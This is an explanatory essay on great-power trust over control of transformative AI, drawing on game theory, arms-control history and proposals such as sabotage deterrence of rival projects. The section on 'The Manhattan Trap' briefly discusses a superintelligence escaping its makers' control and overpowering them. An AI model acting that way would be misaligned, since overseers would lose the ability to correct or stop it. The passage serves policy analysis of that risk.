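# Trust between great powers over the control of transformative AI

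## What one power would have to trust another with

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and officials in each country warn against leaving the technology to the other. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* quotes Donald Trump as telling CBS News in November 2026, "If we don't have it, China's going to have it." He added that this would put the United States at an "unbelievable disadvantage". In TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*, Chinese defence ministry spokesperson Jiang Bin says China opposes using a lead in AI to pursue "absolute military dominance" or to undermine other countries' sovereignty. He was responding to reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted access to American companies' AI, and that US forces had used AI extensively in offensives against Venezuela and Iran.

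Jiang's complaint rests on the inference that a state that has attacked others with the weapons it had will do the same or worse with AI. Political scientists have a good deal of evidence, most of it older than the technology, on whether that inference holds and whether a great power could have any grounds for trusting a rival with transformative AI.

AI is advancing quickly. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage forecast that AI would be capable of most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027. By autumn 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the American companies that build the most capable systems, were calling for slower development, according to Financial Express.

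The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in an interview afterwards that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. In the same interview, he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead, as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

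### The technology and the advantage it might give

Transformative AI is AI that would change economic and military power on the scale of the industrial revolution. Two related terms are defined by ability rather than effect. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that performs a wide range of important tasks at or above human level, with some autonomy. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means a system that exceeds human abilities in every field that matters strategically. Trump's officials, however, use "super intelligence" as their preferred name for AI.

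Control of transformative AI is the power to decide how people build and use such systems. One state, a group of states or an international body could hold it, and the Chinese and American governments have spoken for different arrangements. The Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI "should not be owned by major countries", in Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries, still less dominated by contest* (2026). Four months later, China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, seemed to propose a partnership of two when he said that China and the United States had the capability and the responsibility to develop and govern AI jointly, in Global Times' *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* quotes Trump telling the leaders gathered in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation"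 of AI, though he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate rules for safety.

Control of transformative AI is worth fearing because it could give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power so large that no rival or coalition could resist. Whether AI would give anyone such a lead is disputed.

The main reason to expect one state to pull far ahead of its rivals is that AI may come to do AI research. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes a state that automates the research and uses the improved systems to speed up the next round, so that a small initial lead grows. With a large enough lead, that state could interfere with its rivals' AI projects and build an economic, then an industrial, and finally a military advantage. The outcome depends on the gap between the two sides rather than on any particular invention, so a China whose systems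 stayed nearly as good as America's throughout would be unlikely to lose its position.

Nuclear deterrence is the main reason to doubt that AGI would let one great power overpower another. The political scientist James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI would give no state a reliable "splendid first strike" (an attack that destroys an enemy's whole nuclear arsenal at once) or a perfect defence against retaliation. The planners of such a strike would have to get an enormously complex operation right without a real-world test. Their opponent could use decoys, vary its procedures at random, keep its command systems off any network and find other ways to deliver warheads. Fearon concludes that even a state with a massive economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. Delaney is similarly doubtful about exotic schemes such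 as using swarms of tiny drones to block missile launchers, because dozens of warheads might survive and their owner would probably fire them.

Fearon's argument looks strong on invasion and annihilation, but it does not apply to states without nuclear weapons, and it does not rule out heavy losses short of conquest. Delaney counts China as "near-totally disempowered" if the Communist Party falls or if the country stops being a great power, and an intact arsenal would not guarantee that it remained one. Leaders' beliefs also matter. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out that a government might attack a rival's AI projects because it feared a disarming strike, even if such a strike were technically impossible. Delaney estimates a chance of about 70% that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone built superintelligence. That is one analyst's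 judgement, but it shows why such fears matter even if the figure is inaccurate.

The dispute also determines how much the powers need to trust each other. Beijing can rely on its missiles to deter an American invasion, rather than trusting Washington not to invade, only if Fearon is right.

### Trust, reliance and confidence

A state trusts another when it believes, strongly enough to accept a risk, that the other will not exploit it even when it could. The other state must be able to do harm, because otherwise trust would be unnecessary. The belief must fall short of certainty, and the trusting state must act on it by leaving itself open in a way that it would otherwise avoid. Aaron Hoffman (2002), in *A Conceptualization of Trust in International Relations*, emphasized discretion. He described trust as a willingness to place the fate of one's interests under another's control, in the belief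 that the other will not use its freedom of choice to damage them.

Rivals often keep the peace without trusting each other. During the Cold War each superpower expected the other to hold its fire, because firing would have been suicidal. This is reliance on a rival's interests, and it works just as well with an enemy believed capable of anything. Some reassurances about AI also appeal to interests. Delaney notes that even a United States with a decisive advantage might leave China alone, because a confrontation would draw resources away from explosive economic growth at home, forfeit gains from trade and, if some Chinese missiles survived, put American cities at risk. Beijing could find this persuasive without trusting anyone in Washington. But such reliance is possible only while a confrontation would harm the stronger state. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, with which a state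 would almost certainly get its way, from an "overwhelming" one, with which it would do so at negligible loss to itself. A weaker state facing a rival with an overwhelming advantage would have to depend on trust.

A state that can count its rival's missiles can base its confidence on evidence, and to that extent it can do without trust. Jan Ruzicka and Nicholas Wheeler (2010), in *The Puzzle of Trusting Relationships in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, looked for trust in a treaty that people usually discuss in terms of inspection. The treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, commits most states to forgo nuclear weapons, and international inspectors check their nuclear materials. It also commits the nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but no inspectorate checks whether they do. A state that gave up the bomb partly in return for that promise took a risk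 by trusting the nuclear powers to keep it.

With AI, inspection may be able to cover only a small share of what a state would otherwise have to take on trust. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, observe that military and civilian uses of AI are deeply integrated and often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to see a state's military and economic secrets to learn much.

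Control of transformative AI could outlast any leader now in office, so a government would need to trust not only the other country's current leader but also whoever came next and the institutions that constrained them. In Shenzhen, CNA reported, Trump assured Xi that the two countries would "never have a problem" while he and Xi were running them. Taken literally, that assurance lasts only while both men are in power. Trump's party had just lost both chambers of Congress, and analysts who spoke to CNA already doubted how much he could still deliver. China would also have to consider American companies. Delaney points out that private firms now make many of the key decisions about AI development, though he expects the government to take a larger part if China threatens to intervene.

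### How anyone could tell

Researchers use indirect measures of trust because nobody can observe a belief and leaders often have reasons to misreport theirs. A president overstates his trust at a summit and may well understate it when facing a hawkish legislature.

Leaders' private statements are one kind of evidence of whether a government trusts another. Minutes, diaries and intelligence assessments record what officials told each other when they had no foreign audience to impress. These records are probably the most direct evidence, but they usually become public decades later. Another kind of evidence is the concessions a government accepts. A government that signs terms that would hurt it badly if the other side cheated may trust the other side, or it may have had no better offer.

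In *Trusting Relationships in International Politics* (2014), Vincent Keating and Jan Ruzicka argued that the usual signs of trust between states were too weak. Scholars had been inferring trust from cooperation, from the language of trust and from the calculated acceptance of vulnerability. By those measures, the United States and the Soviet Union would sometimes have seemed to trust each other, but Keating and Ruzicka deny that they did. They proposed looking instead at whether a state hedges, meaning that it keeps some protection in case the other side stops cooperating, such as spare forces, a second supplier or an ally in reserve. If a state drops its hedges, or never sets any up although it could, there is reason to think that it trusts the other side. Their example of a trusting relationship was the alliance between the United States and Japan.

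By this test there is very little trust between Washington and Beijing over AI. CNA reported that a new American rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, requiring licences to ship advanced AI chips to five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia. The rule, it said, closes a route by which Chinese firms had used such chips in foreign data centres. China is also hedging. AsiaOne reported Bessent as saying that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for the H200, the best chip Nvidia may sell them, while they tried to build their own supply. The agreement on human involvement in military decisions did not require either government to give up these precautions.

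Hedging is an ambiguous sign of distrust. A state may fail to hedge because it can't afford to or hasn't noticed the danger. It may also do something that looks like a hedge for reasons that have little to do with its rival. China would want a domestic chip industry even if it trusted America completely, and one analyst CNA interviewed thought the quarrel in Trump's cabinet over chip exports looked more like an internal power struggle than a confrontation with China. Still, a protection that a government pays to keep is harder to fake than a friendly public statement. For AI, where the private records are still closed, it is the best indicator outsiders have.

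### Keeping an agreement and using an advantage

A government deciding whether to trust a rival with transformative AI has two kinds of trust to consider. Trust in compliance is the belief that the rival will keep the terms of an agreement, such as a limit on the computing power either side uses to train its systems. Trust in restraint is the belief that the rival would not use a large advantage in power to coerce or attack others.

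One power can trust another to keep an agreement without trusting it with sole control of a powerful technology. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles while each other's inspectors watched. American officials had good grounds to think that the Soviets were destroying the missiles as promised, but they did not conclude that it would be safe for the Soviet Union to have the world's only nuclear arsenal.

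A state that keeps an arms treaty does so while its rival can still catch it cheating, retaliate or rebuild the weapons, so even an untrustworthy state may comply to avoid those consequences. A decisive strategic advantage would remove them. Delaney considers two promises that Washington might make to Beijing: that it will not seek such an advantage, or that it will not use one to force regime change in China. Inspectors could in principle help check compliance with the first. For the second, Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would bind it afterwards, since the normal mechanisms of international pressure would no longer apply. Political scientists call this a commitment problem: the state making the promise will later have both the power and the motive to break it. Delaney adds that China has historical grounds for suspicion, because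 the United States has sometimes pursued regime change against governments that it saw as challenging its core interests.

Delaney mentions one possible workaround, in which the United States would write into the specifications of its AI systems that they must not help to overthrow foreign governments and must block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. If this worked, Beijing could rely less on the goodwill of later presidents and more on checking what the systems' builders had done. Beijing would also have to believe that the rule could not be removed, and Delaney says Washington may be reluctant to bind itself this tightly.

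The evidence divides along the same line. The history of arms and technology agreements bears mainly on compliance, as does research on inspection, which can establish what a state has built but not what it would do with it. Counts of wars and interventions bear on restraint, because they record how states behaved when they had the power to choose. This evidence is imperfect, since no state has yet held a decisive advantage over all the others. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb, from 1945 to 1949, is perhaps the closest case, but it was short. Cases in which a state gave up a weapons programme and was later attacked bear on both compliance and restraint, because they can involve a broken assurance as well as a use of superior force. Other research examines whether people draw conclusions from past conduct at all, using archives to find what leaders inferred about their rivals, statistics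 to test whether states with a certain record were treated differently, and experiments and polls to study how officials and citizens reason when a researcher controls the facts they see. This research concerns how trust forms, but a state can win trust that it does not deserve. Formal theory shows which kinds of conduct could separate a state that deserves trust from one that is biding its time. It includes the assurance game, in which two states would each prefer mutual restraint but fear being the only one to show it.

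## What game theory says past conduct can reveal

Suppose two powers must each decide whether to race for transformative AI or hold back. Game theorists use letters for the values each power places on the four possible outcomes. R is the value of both holding back, T of racing while the rival holds back, P of both racing, and S of holding back while the rival races.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state's best outcome is to race while its rival holds back. Mutual restraint is second best, mutual racing is third, and holding back while the rival races is worst. Each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race, although both would have preferred mutual restraint. Trust can't help them, because a state that was certain of its rival's restraint would still race to get its best outcome.

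In the assurance game, also called the "stag hunt" or "trust dilemma", the payoff from mutual restraint (R) is larger than the payoff from racing while the rival holds back (T). A state therefore prefers to hold back if it expects its rival to do the same, but still prefers to race if it expects its rival to race. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable because neither state gains by changing course alone. Two states with no hostile aims toward each other can therefore end up racing because each fears that the other will.

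### How much trust is enough

Governments do not know which of these games they are in. The political scientist Andrew Kydd built a theory of trust around that uncertainty in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and the book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). In his model, each state knows its own preferences but not its rival's. The rival may be a security-seeking state, which prefers mutual restraint to exploiting the other side, or an expansionist one, which would exploit the other side's restraint. Kydd defines trust as the probability a state assigns to its rival being security-seeking.

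The payoffs determine how high that probability must be. Call it p, and assume for now that a security-seeking rival will certainly hold back and an expansionist one will certainly race. A state that holds back can expect pR + (1 − p)S. A state that races can expect pT + (1 − p)P. Holding back is at least as good as racing when p(R − T) is at least (1 − p)(P − S), so the least trust that makes restraint worthwhile is

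p* = (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T))

A state that holds back while its rival races loses P − S. If it races when its rival would have held back, it loses R − T. When the first loss is large compared with the second, holding back makes sense only if the state is very sure its rival will too.

Suppose R = 10, T = 8 and P = 0. If being exploited is a setback worth S = −2, then p* is 2/(2 + 2), or 0.5, and a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least as likely to be security-seeking as not. If the rival would gain lasting dominance, S might be −10, and p* would be 10/(10 + 2), or about 0.83. The larger loss raises the trust required even if the chance of cheating is the same. These values, like the probabilities below, are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

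The probability p measures how likely the rival is to comply, but S depends on what the rival would do with its lead if it cheated. If it is equally likely to settle for a modest gain (S = −2) and to dominate (S = −10), the expected value of S is −6 and p* is 0.75. The more a state doubts its rival's restraint, the more confident it must be that the rival will comply before it cooperates. In practice, the two beliefs are hard to separate, since a state willing to cheat for an advantage is presumably also more likely to abuse it.

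A security-seeking rival may also be frightened. Suppose it would hold back only nine times in ten because it isn't sure of the first state. If the first state needs a probability of at least 0.83 that the rival will hold back, it then needs a probability of about 0.93 that the rival is security-seeking. If it can't be that confident, it races, which confirms the rival's fear.

### What one crisis is worth as evidence

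Past conduct is informative in this model only because expansionist and security-seeking states behave differently. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from evidence, gives the amount by which an act should change an observer's view of a rival. The observer multiplies the odds that the rival is security-seeking by the probability that a security-seeking state would have acted that way, divided by the probability that an expansionist state would have.

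Suppose a security-seeking state uses force in a crisis with probability 0.1 and an expansionist state with probability 0.4. Suppose also that in some crises a state must pass up a real gain to hold back, and that in those crises a security-seeking state holds back with probability 0.9 and an expansionist state with probability 0.2.

| What the rival does | Chance if security-seeking | Chance if expansionist | Trust afterwards, starting from 0.5 | Trust afterwards, starting from 0.2 |
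|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses force | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Holds back in an ordinary crisis | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Holds back when restraint is expensive | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.53 |

If trust starts at 0.5, one use of force cuts it to 0.2, but one act of ordinary restraint raises it only to 0.6. On these numbers, expansionist states also hold back in most crises, so restraint doesn't distinguish them well from other states. It takes four peaceful crises in a row to raise trust just above the threshold of 0.83. That calculation treats each crisis as independent evidence, which overstates the evidence if one cautious leader handled all four. A single act of restraint that requires substantial sacrifice raises trust to 0.82, just short of the threshold.

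How far a use of force should lower trust depends on how much more likely an expansionist state is to fight than a security-seeking one, and that ratio varies with circumstances. A security-seeking state with many allies to defend, or with hostile neighbours, might fight nearly as often as an expansionist one. If the probability of fighting were 0.3 for the security-seeking state and 0.4 for the expansionist one, a use of force would lower trust only from 0.5 to 0.43. This is the main difficulty with Jiang Bin's inference from American offensives against Venezuela and Iran to American conduct with AI. To judge that inference, one would need to know how often a security-seeking state with America's reach and commitments would have fought, as well as how often America has.

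It is also often unclear which of a state's goals an act reveals. In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (2026), Brandon Yoder points out that a state with hostile aims has a motive to claim that its aggressive acts concern only matters the observer cares little about. A benign state would give the same explanation truthfully. If the United States attacked a weak oil producer, Beijing might conclude that Washington attacks whoever it can, or only that it attacks countries that can't hit back. Only the first conclusion would help Beijing much in predicting how Washington would treat a rival with nuclear weapons, although the second would become relevant if AI ever left China unable to hit back.

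An observer may also misread the act itself. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025) surveys models in which one side mistakes the other's conduct for aggression. In these models, misperceptions that both sides know about eventually give way to cooperation, but private ones can trap the two sides in conflict. Limited memory makes conflict recur in cycles. Finding out whether real leaders revise their beliefs in anything like this way requires archival and statistical evidence.

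### Signals that an expansionist state would not send

Besides behaving well when crises arise, a state that wants trust can send a costly signal, an act that an expansionist state would lose too much by imitating. Kydd found that trustworthy states can reassure each other this way if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. There is good reason to expect that they are, because both types lose equally when a rival exploits them, but only the expansionist state also gives up a chance to exploit the rival by cooperating.

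Kydd's game has two rounds. The states choose between restraint and exploitation over something fairly small, observe each other's choice, and choose again over something larger. If the stakes in the first round are too low, an expansionist state will show restraint so that it can exploit the other state when more is at stake. If they are too high, a frightened security-seeking state won't risk restraint. At stakes between these limits, only security-seeking states show restraint, so restraint in the first round identifies them.

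*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) illustrates the game with payoffs that make the range easy to work out. A security-seeking state gets 2 for mutual restraint and 1 for exploiting the other state. An expansionist state gets 1 for mutual restraint and 2 for exploiting the other. Either type gets 0 when neither state holds back and −1 when it is exploited. Let t be the initial level of trust, which is below one half, and let the first round be worth α times as much as the second.

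An expansionist state that pretends to be benign in round one loses α in that round, whichever type it meets. In return it gets a chance t of exploiting a trusting partner in round two, and that chance is worth 2t. So it will not pretend if α is at least 2t. A security-seeking state that holds back in round one has a chance t of gaining α + 2, because it avoids spoiling a good partnership, and a chance 1 − t of losing α. It accepts that risk if α is at most 2t/(1 − 2t).

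With trust at one in three, the first round can be worth anywhere from two-thirds to two times the value of the second. With trust at one in ten, the range narrows to between 0.2 and 0.25 times the value of the second. Some range exists however low trust is, which is the basis of Kydd's claim that security-seeking states can always find a way to reassure each other. But two deeply suspicious governments would have to judge the size of the first step very precisely without knowing each other's payoffs.

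The claim contradicts offensive realism, which holds that states can almost never know each other's intentions and must assume the worst. Yoder and Haynes tested the claim on 321 people at Purdue University, almost all undergraduates. A computer paired them at random, assigned each a benign or hostile role, and varied the stakes of the first round. Each player knew the chance that the other was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. Two benign players who cooperated in the second round earned a dollar each.

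The players responded to the stakes roughly as Kydd's model predicts, but more weakly. When the first round was worth a fifth of the second, fewer than 60% of the cooperative signals came from benign players. When it was worth twice as much, nearly 85% did. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate, but even then the rate was only a little over 40%, or 54% among pairs that began with high trust. When trust was low, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80% of the time even at intermediate stakes, so the starting level of trust mattered more than Kydd had claimed. Many players also hurt their own interests by being too pessimistic. In conditions where a benign player should have cooperated in the first round, 43% of choices were defections, and the players who defected were worse at guessing their partners' types.

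How students play for a dollar is weak evidence of how a president or a general secretary would behave, and Yoder and Haynes accept that experienced officials might follow the model more closely. But the students knew the exact payoffs and the exact chance that their partner was benign, and no government dealing with a rival over AI knows either.

Kydd's historical example is Mikhail Gorbachev, who took largely unilateral steps to disengage from Europe in the late 1980s. An expansionist Soviet leader would not have taken these steps, so they eventually convinced even very suspicious Western observers that Gorbachev was not expansionist. The case illustrates the theory but does not test it, because a theorist can fit almost any sequence of events to some combination of beliefs and preferences.

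Signals of that kind harm honest states as well as dishonest ones. Political scientists distinguish between tying one's hands, which makes a promise harmful to break later, and sinking costs, which means accepting a loss up front. A state that ties its hands and keeps its word loses nothing. According to Yoder, states have plenty of ways to tie their hands when making threats but few when offering reassurance. A leader who backs down from a public threat looks weak at home, but hawkish voters may not mind if he breaks a conciliatory promise to a rival. States offering reassurance are therefore left mostly with sunk costs, such as cutting forces or giving up territory that would be useful for defence. A government that ordered its own AI laboratories to slow down would be sinking costs in this way, since it would lose ground to every other country as well as to the rival it hoped to reassure.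 An honest government might well refuse, and its rival could not tell that refusal from an expansionist government's.

### When power is about to shift

Past good conduct is more useful as evidence of a rival's intentions when the rival's chance to do harm stays about the same from one crisis to the next. Transformative AI might change that chance greatly and quickly, and good conduct would then lose much of its value as evidence. A rising state that is still weak has to behave well whatever its intentions. An expansionist state has a further motive to do so, because early aggression would provoke stronger states into stopping its rise. Expansionist and non-expansionist states therefore show restraint with nearly the same probability, so by Bayes' rule an observer who sees restraint learns almost nothing about which type it faces.

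Yoder thinks this explains why Americans found China's intentions so hard to judge after the Cold War. In the early 2000s China had done little to challenge the existing order, but even a hostile China would have cooperated then to keep growing without opposition. Washington hedged, which may have had a side benefit. *Hedging for Better Bets* (Yoder 2019) found that limited containment, short of war, reduces a rising state's incentive to send dishonest signals. An expansionist state that can't count on rising unopposed has less to gain from hiding its aims.

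The same reasoning makes a dominant state's conduct more informative. Yoder remarks that a declining power has probably already revealed its preferences at its peak, when it faced the fewest constraints. If so, what the United States did with its power after 1991 is better evidence of American intentions than China's quiet decades are of Chinese intentions. It is still imperfect evidence of how the United States would use transformative AI, because Russia and China could both have destroyed American cities throughout that period, and a state with a decisive strategic advantage would not face that threat.

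Even a government that understood its rival's present intentions perfectly might have reason to attack. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), James Fearon showed that because war is costly, there is, under very broad conditions, some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. If one state has an 80% chance of winning, for example, the two could divide what is in dispute roughly 80 to 20 and avoid the cost of war. Theorists who treat states as rational therefore have to explain why states sometimes fail to settle. One explanation is that each side has private information about its strength and resolve and a motive to misrepresent it. The other is the commitment problem, which would also undermine an American promise not to use a decisive advantage against China.

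A state that expects to become weaker faces this problem in a simple form. It attacks early when

value of fighting now > the most its rival can concede now + what it can still secure once it is weaker

Suppose everything in dispute is worth 100, of which 10 comes before the shift in power and 90 after. The declining state would win a war today with probability 0.6 and suffer damage worth 15, so fighting now is worth 45 to it (0.6 × 100 − 15). After the shift, its chance of winning falls to 0.2, and it could extract only 3 by threatening war (0.2 × 90 − 15). Even if its rival conceded the whole of the first 10, peace would be worth only 13 to the declining state, so it attacks before the shift.

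An even split of the 100 would leave both states better off than war, from which the rising state can expect only 25 (0.4 × 100 − 15). The rising state would gladly promise an even split, perhaps sincerely, but nobody could hold it to that promise once it was strong. Powell (2006) argued that several seemingly different kinds of war, including preventive wars and pre-emptive attacks, come from this one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power that the states can't bargain away beforehand.

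A good record could in principle prevent the attack. The declining state would wait if it saw a probability of about 0.76 or more that its rival would leave it half of the later stake. One act of restraint that required a large sacrifice would be enough, since it brought trust to 0.82 in the earlier example. But the record reflects the government that made it. If there is a one in ten chance that a less scrupulous government will be in office by the time the advantage arrives, trust falls from 0.82 to 0.74, which is too low. The record should count for even less if the state built it while others could still punish it.

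In this example, the declining state would do better to accept its decline if the damage it suffered from fighting exceeded 50, and a nuclear war would do far more damage than that. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and concludes that the commitment problem in particular creates a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops it. The size of that risk depends heavily on whether a state could stop its rival's project by means less destructive than war.

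### Is a race for superintelligence an assurance game?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that it is, and that the usual case for racing is therefore self-defeating. They grant the assumptions that advocates of an American race need and ask what else follows from them. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally, with their own survival as the main goal.

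One consequence is a danger of war, because if an American superintelligence would put China at America's mercy, China has reason to attack the data centres before the system is finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without this risk. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the United States has no rival to race against. China might not notice the project, but they consider this unlikely because a project of that size would be hard to hide. Or China might expect to win, which implies a very close race with no time to spare for safety.

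They also argue that the race raises the danger of losing control of the system. AI would give a decisive advantage only if it improved very fast, since rivals could keep up with slow progress or interfere with it. But fast improvement leaves the least time to develop ways to control the system, and a system that could overpower foreign armies could also overpower its makers. Even if it obeyed, the few people in charge of it would have so much power at home that American democracy might not survive. Katzke and Futerman therefore conclude that each state would rather forgo superintelligence than build it, provided the other forgoes it too, which makes R larger than T.

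In the paper's payoff table, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a mutual race is worth 1. If only one state holds back, one gets 2 and the other gets 0. In the usual order, with the row player's payoff first, the state that holds back alone gets the 2. Restraint would then be better whatever the rival did, so there would be no dilemma, which contradicts the paper's text. In the opposite order, the payoffs describe an assurance game, with R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. The threshold is then 1/9, so a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will.

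That figure is so low largely because S is only slightly worse than P, which would mean that a state that held back while its rival built superintelligence was hardly worse off than one that had raced. Yet Katzke and Futerman's premise is that being at an adversary's mercy is the worst thing that can happen to a state. If S is −10 and the other values stay the same, the threshold rises to 0.58. They say that the trust required falls as mutual restraint becomes more attractive relative to a mutual race. This holds if the race is nearly as terrible as losing it, but not in general. With R = 10, T = 8 and S = −10, lowering P from 0 to −8 lowers the threshold from 0.83 to 0.5. If a race would merely be expensive, the threshold stays high.

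Another of their examples leads to a much stricter standard. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and gives itself a 90% chance of controlling the system. It sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States abstains, and it considers a Chinese victory as bad as a loss of control. It therefore builds, accepting a 10% risk of catastrophe to avoid a 20% one. It would abstain only if it were at least 90% sure that China would too. Both this figure and the 11% are consistent with superintelligence being dangerous to everyone. They differ so much because the United States in this example expects to control what it builds.

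The argument therefore depends on how dangerous each government thinks the technology is. Suppose a state values a safe victory at 12, mutual restraint at 10, and a disaster at −10. If it puts the chance of disaster at 18%, racing alone is worth 8 to it, as in the first example above, and it is playing an assurance game. If it puts the chance below about 9%, racing alone is worth more than 10, and no amount of trust would make it hold back. Its estimate could fall that far just because it became more confident in its engineers, without it becoming any more aggressive, but its rival would face the same threat as from an expansionist state.

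If one government is expansionist in this way, or the other side merely suspects that it is, the situation becomes something like a prisoner's dilemma again. A government's history of wars is weak evidence of such expansionism. How it has handled other dangerous technologies, or its own AI accidents, would be better evidence. Scott Bessent's insistence on keeping the American lead suggests that at least one important official thinks the lead is worth having. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that large language models will lead to superintelligence, so they may not yet share the fear on which the assurance game depends.

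The domestic part of the argument has a different weakness. Losing democracy would harm American citizens, but not obviously the handful of people who would control the system. The prospect also gives China's leaders, who already rule without competitive elections, little reason to hold back. The argument therefore has to depend mostly on war and loss of control, the only dangers that threaten everyone.

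Katzke and Futerman's conclusion is best read as conditional on what each government believes about winning the race. If both believe that winning is likely to be disastrous, and each knows that the other believes it, even modest trust may be enough for an agreement. Katzke and Futerman think imperfect detection of cheating would then suffice. If either government thinks it can win safely, a better reputation won't help either of them reach an agreement.

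### Relying on sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, have similar fears but want to depend on threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, modelled on nuclear mutual assured destruction. Any state that bids for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, perhaps first by covertly degrading the training of its AI systems and eventually by physically attacking its data centres. The three believe that the great powers are already close to this situation, because such projects are easy to damage.

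Hendrycks and colleagues cite two precedents for considering a preventive attack on a rival. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. To keep such thinking from leading to war over AI, they recommend that states agree on which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

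In the assurance game, the threat of sabotage changes two of the payoffs. Racing alone (T) becomes less attractive, because the project will probably fail. Holding back while the rival races (S) becomes less dangerous, because a state that finds its rival cheating can still wreck the project. If T falls from 8 to 0 and S rises from −10 to −4, with R still at 10 and P at 0, the threshold drops from 0.83 to 0.29, so a state could hold back even if it mostly distrusted its rival.

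Delaney, who collected objections from researchers at several policy institutes, doubts that the threat would work so well. For it to work, China must first expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, which he thinks is about 70% likely. China must then respond with sabotage that delays the American project by at least six months, and the United States must back down rather than risk a world war. He gives each of the last two conditions about a 60% chance if the earlier ones hold, so the overall chance of success is roughly 25%. The exact number hardly matters, but each condition could easily fail.

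No single event marks the point at which a rival's AI project becomes intolerable. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but a state can expand its data centres and training runs gradually, without ever giving its rival an obvious moment to act. Delaney reports the reply that vague limits can deter too: Russia is more careful because it doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft. China could also start with minor cyberattacks to show where its limits lie. But the United States might take these for a bluff, since China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. The United States might also move its computing underground or spread it over many sites. AI computing is at present concentrated in a few places and fairly easy to damage, so these defences would take time and money, and the delay might let China catch up.

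Sabotage doesn't remove the need for trust. Yoder repeats the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that "stop or I'll shoot" works only if the target believes it won't be shot once it stops. If Washington expected Chinese attacks to continue whatever it did, or expected China to sabotage American projects while expanding its own, it would have no reason to slow down. Delaney therefore thinks China would have to limit its own development in return, and probably would if it feared superintelligence enough to attack. The two states would then have an agreement, and each would have the usual doubts about whether the other was complying. The threat of sabotage would only reduce the harm to one side if the other broke its promise.

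Sabotage would also be hard to interpret. A security-seeking state would attack a rival's data centre to prevent its own subjugation, and an expansionist state would do so to clear the way for its own project. Both kinds of state might be likely to attack, in which case an attack should barely change anyone's estimate of the attacker's motives. But an observer who applied the probabilities for the use of force in an ordinary crisis would cut its trust in the attacker from 0.5 to 0.2.

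## Counting wars and interventions

The journalist Robert Wright thinks America's use of force gives the world reason to fear American control of AI. In his newsletter, Nonzero, in February 2026, he granted for the sake of argument that China's authoritarian system makes a Chinese lead in AI worrying, and asked why an American lead shouldn't be worrying too, in a different way.

Wright's evidence is a list of seven American attacks, under five presidents from both parties, that he considers violations of the United Nations Charter. The Charter bans force between states except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorization. The United States invaded Grenada in 1983 and Panama in 1989, bombed Serbia in 1999 and invaded Iraq in 2003. In 2020 an American air strike in Iraq killed ten people, including Iran's top military commander. The United States bombed Iran in June 2025 and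 attacked Venezuela in January 2026. Wright leaves out the 1995 bombing of Bosnia, which the Security Council had authorized, and cases he thinks are only arguably illegal, such as the interventions in Syria and Libya. He also leaves out economic pressure, such as the blockade of Cuba. He says China has not launched a military assault on a sovereign nation since 1979, when it invaded Vietnam and withdrew a month later.

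Wright then imagines an extraterrestrial who has watched Earth for fifty years and favours neither country. A friend asks which country would do more damage if a new technology suddenly gave it dominance over the planet. Wright doubts that the answer is obviously China. He doesn't claim that China would be safe, and he thinks neither set of fears can be dismissed. He wants the two governments to talk, with some form of international governance as the long-term goal.

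The extraterrestrial's question, like Wright's list, concerns trust in restraint rather than trust in compliance.

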